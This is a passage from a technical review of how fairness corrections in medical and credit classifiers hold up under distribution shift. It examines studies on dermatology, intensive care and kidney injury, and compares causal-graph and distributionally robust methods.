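The clearest clinical evidence comes from Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. One of their two examples is a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the American test data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

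To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a simple causal graph in which age and sex influence the condition, and all three influence the image. For each variable, they reweighted the two data sets to balance its causes, then tested whether the variable still differed between them. Patients were older in Colombia, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the US. After balancing for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed, even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, among women over 65 with one group of growths, the median number of photographs per case was three in the US and five in Colombia.

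When a condition becomes more or less common, the label rate for a given image usually changes too. Suppose a pattern is four times as likely in people with the condition as in people without it. If 10% of patients have the condition, 31% of those with the pattern have it. If 30% of patients have the condition, 63% of those with the pattern do. An adversary that has to reproduce the American rate for this pattern cannot choose the Colombian one. The images changed as well, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, though in principle they could.

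Clinicians mostly recorded sex in the American data, while the Colombian patients reported their own. The source also contained medical histories and symptoms that the target lacked. A method that requires the same x and a in both datasets would have to drop those features and assume that the two ways of recording sex agree.

### Intensive care within one hospital

For their other case, Schrouff and colleagues used intensive care records collected at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The source was 17,641 patients in general units, and the target was 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The model used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days.

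The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both the general and cardiac units. In the general units, the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups, but in the cardiac units it was more accurate for them. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7.

The researchers adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages in the general units. In those units, the equalized odds gap fell to about 0.00001 and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. This is much stronger evidence that fairness corrections can make predictions less fair under a shift than the German credit demonstration, because the change of unit was real and the increase was well outside the variation between model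 runs.

This shift also fits Definition 1 better. Age, sex, previous illnesses and treatments all differed between the units, but in tests that balanced these variables, there was no significant difference in how often patients stayed longer than three days. The real labels may therefore lie in or near the set that Ξ allows. The evidence is limited, since the tests compare only averages and can miss small changes. The records for this task also omit the reason for admission, which probably affects all the other variables, including the length of stay.

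Even if the label rates are stable, the density ratio that the game requires for each patient is hard to estimate. The task has 59,351 features, more than three for every patient in the source, and two principal components are unlikely to capture the differences in treatments and previous illnesses between cardiac and general medicine.

### Choosing stable features from a causal graph

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, replace the assumption about all the features with an assumption about only a few chosen features. The user draws a causal graph and adds a node C for the place where the data come from. An arrow from C to a variable means the process behind that variable may differ between places.

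In their case study, the outcome is acute kidney injury, a sudden decline in kidney function. C affects the patients' demographics and how often doctors order a blood urea nitrogen test, which helps predict the injury. The algorithm ranks subsets of features by their error in the source and takes the best subset S for which the graph implies

P_trg(Y | S) = P_src(Y | S)

P_trg(S | Y, A) = P_src(S | Y, A)

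It then trains an ordinary fair classifier on S, which here contains the demographics, previous illnesses, vital signs and all laboratory tests except the urea test. The version above is for equalized odds. Demographic parity instead requires the distribution of S within each group to stay the same.

If S includes the group, the two equations together allow only the sizes of the groups to differ between the two places. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive label given S equal the group's overall odds times a ratio that depends on P(S | Y, A). Since neither the odds given S nor that ratio changes, the group's overall odds cannot change either, and each group has the same joint distribution of S and Y in both places.

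The invented lender's problem is outside these limits. Job type affects repayment, and the share of salaried people in group 0 falls from 50% to 20%. If S includes job type, the salaried share of repayers in that group falls from 80% to 50%, which violates the lower equation. If S excludes job type, the group's repayment rate falls from 50% to 32%, which violates the upper one. Either way, the algorithm would return no classifier. Definition 1 permits this shift as long as repayment rates within each job type stay the same.

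Singh and colleagues' approach does better when a feature changes its meaning. Doctors may skip the urea test for patients who seem healthy, so a missing result in the source data helps predict injury. If a new hospital skips the test for other reasons, the injury rate among patients without a result changes. The covariate shift assumption then fails for the full set of features, and a Ξ that includes the missing result could exclude the real labels. Dropping the test before playing the game would solve this particular problem, so the two methods could work together.

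Both rely on knowledge that the target features alone do not provide. Covariate shift is itself an assumption about the graph, that the label does not depend on place once all the features are known. Singh and colleagues need a more detailed graph, and they acknowledge that testing their assumptions requires labelled target data, except for those specific to demographic parity. But the graph makes each assumption explicit enough for a doctor to dispute.

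The method may not be usable on real shifts. According to Schrouff and colleagues, it cannot handle the dermatology case because the frequency of the conditions changed directly. They found no such change in the intensive care case, but the graph still ruled out every observed feature.

### What the kidney study measured

The kidney study used 24,852 hospital admissions, but the shift was artificial. Singh and colleagues put two thirds of the admissions in the source and then removed half of the women from it, which reduced their share from 40% to 25%. In the target, they deleted the urea result from a random half of the admissions. These are the median results over 50 runs:

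| Features | Fairness constraint | Equalized odds violation | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| All | Yes | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| Stable only | No | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| Stable only | Yes | 0.019 | 0.645 |

The violation is the largest difference between one sex's error rate and the overall rate. The precision-recall area measures how well the model ranks patients with the injury above patients without it. Random ranking would give an area of about 0.21.

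Choosing stable features improved the ranking, but once the constraint was in place, the fairness violation was 0.019 with either set of features. There was little room for it to fall further, because the target has about 1,700 patients with the injury, and a perfectly fair rule that finds half of them would show a violation of about 0.01 from sampling noise alone. The experiment therefore supports choosing stable features to keep predictions useful, but gives no evidence that this helps fairness transfer.

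### The worst-case claim

Singh and colleagues also claim that their classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair rule, over all targets that satisfy the assumptions. The theorem covers demographic parity and equal true positive or true negative rates, but not equalized odds, the criterion in the kidney study. For any competing fair rule, their proof constructs a target in which the discarded features are pure noise and the rule's error is at least as high as the proposed classifier's error in the source.

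That is not enough, because the proposed classifier may do worse in some other target. Suppose the lender must approve the same share of each group. Applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 1, and are distributed like the squares of such numbers in group 0, so they tend to be lower there. If group 0 makes up 90% of the source, the best fair rule approves about 31% of each group and is wrong for 20% of group 0 and 29% of group 1. A rule that approves half of each group is wrong for 25% of both. In a target that is almost entirely group 1, the proposed rule has an error near 29%, so the rule that approves half has the better worst case.

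The claim holds if group proportions also stay fixed. Otherwise the lender would have to optimise for the least favourable mix of groups, which the algorithm does not do. Definition 1 avoids this by using the target's observed group sizes.

### Allowing the labels to change

More recent methods relax the link to source label rates in other ways. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) adds synthetic examples to the training data for three kinds of medical task, and reports higher accuracy and smaller fairness gaps under shift. The generator can learn what patients elsewhere look like from unlabelled data, but it needs labelled examples to learn which images go with which diagnosis, so it has no obvious way to account for a change in that relationship.

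*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary alter both features and labels. Each group has its own Wasserstein ball around its training data, and training concentrates on the groups with the highest worst-case loss. Such a ball can contain labels that Ξ would exclude. In the lender's source, moving the repayment rates of group 0 from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30% requires changing ten labels out of 100. If changing a label counts as one unit of distance, a radius of 0.1 is enough. Changing the mix of jobs at the same time requires a larger radius.

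For neural networks, Konti and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty on distance whose strength the user sets. They judge the method by its accuracy in each group, but groups with equal accuracy can have different true positive rates. Suppose 20 of 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. A rule that approves nobody in the first group, and all 20 repayers plus 20 defaulters in the second, is 80% accurate in both, but its true positive rates are 0% and 100%.
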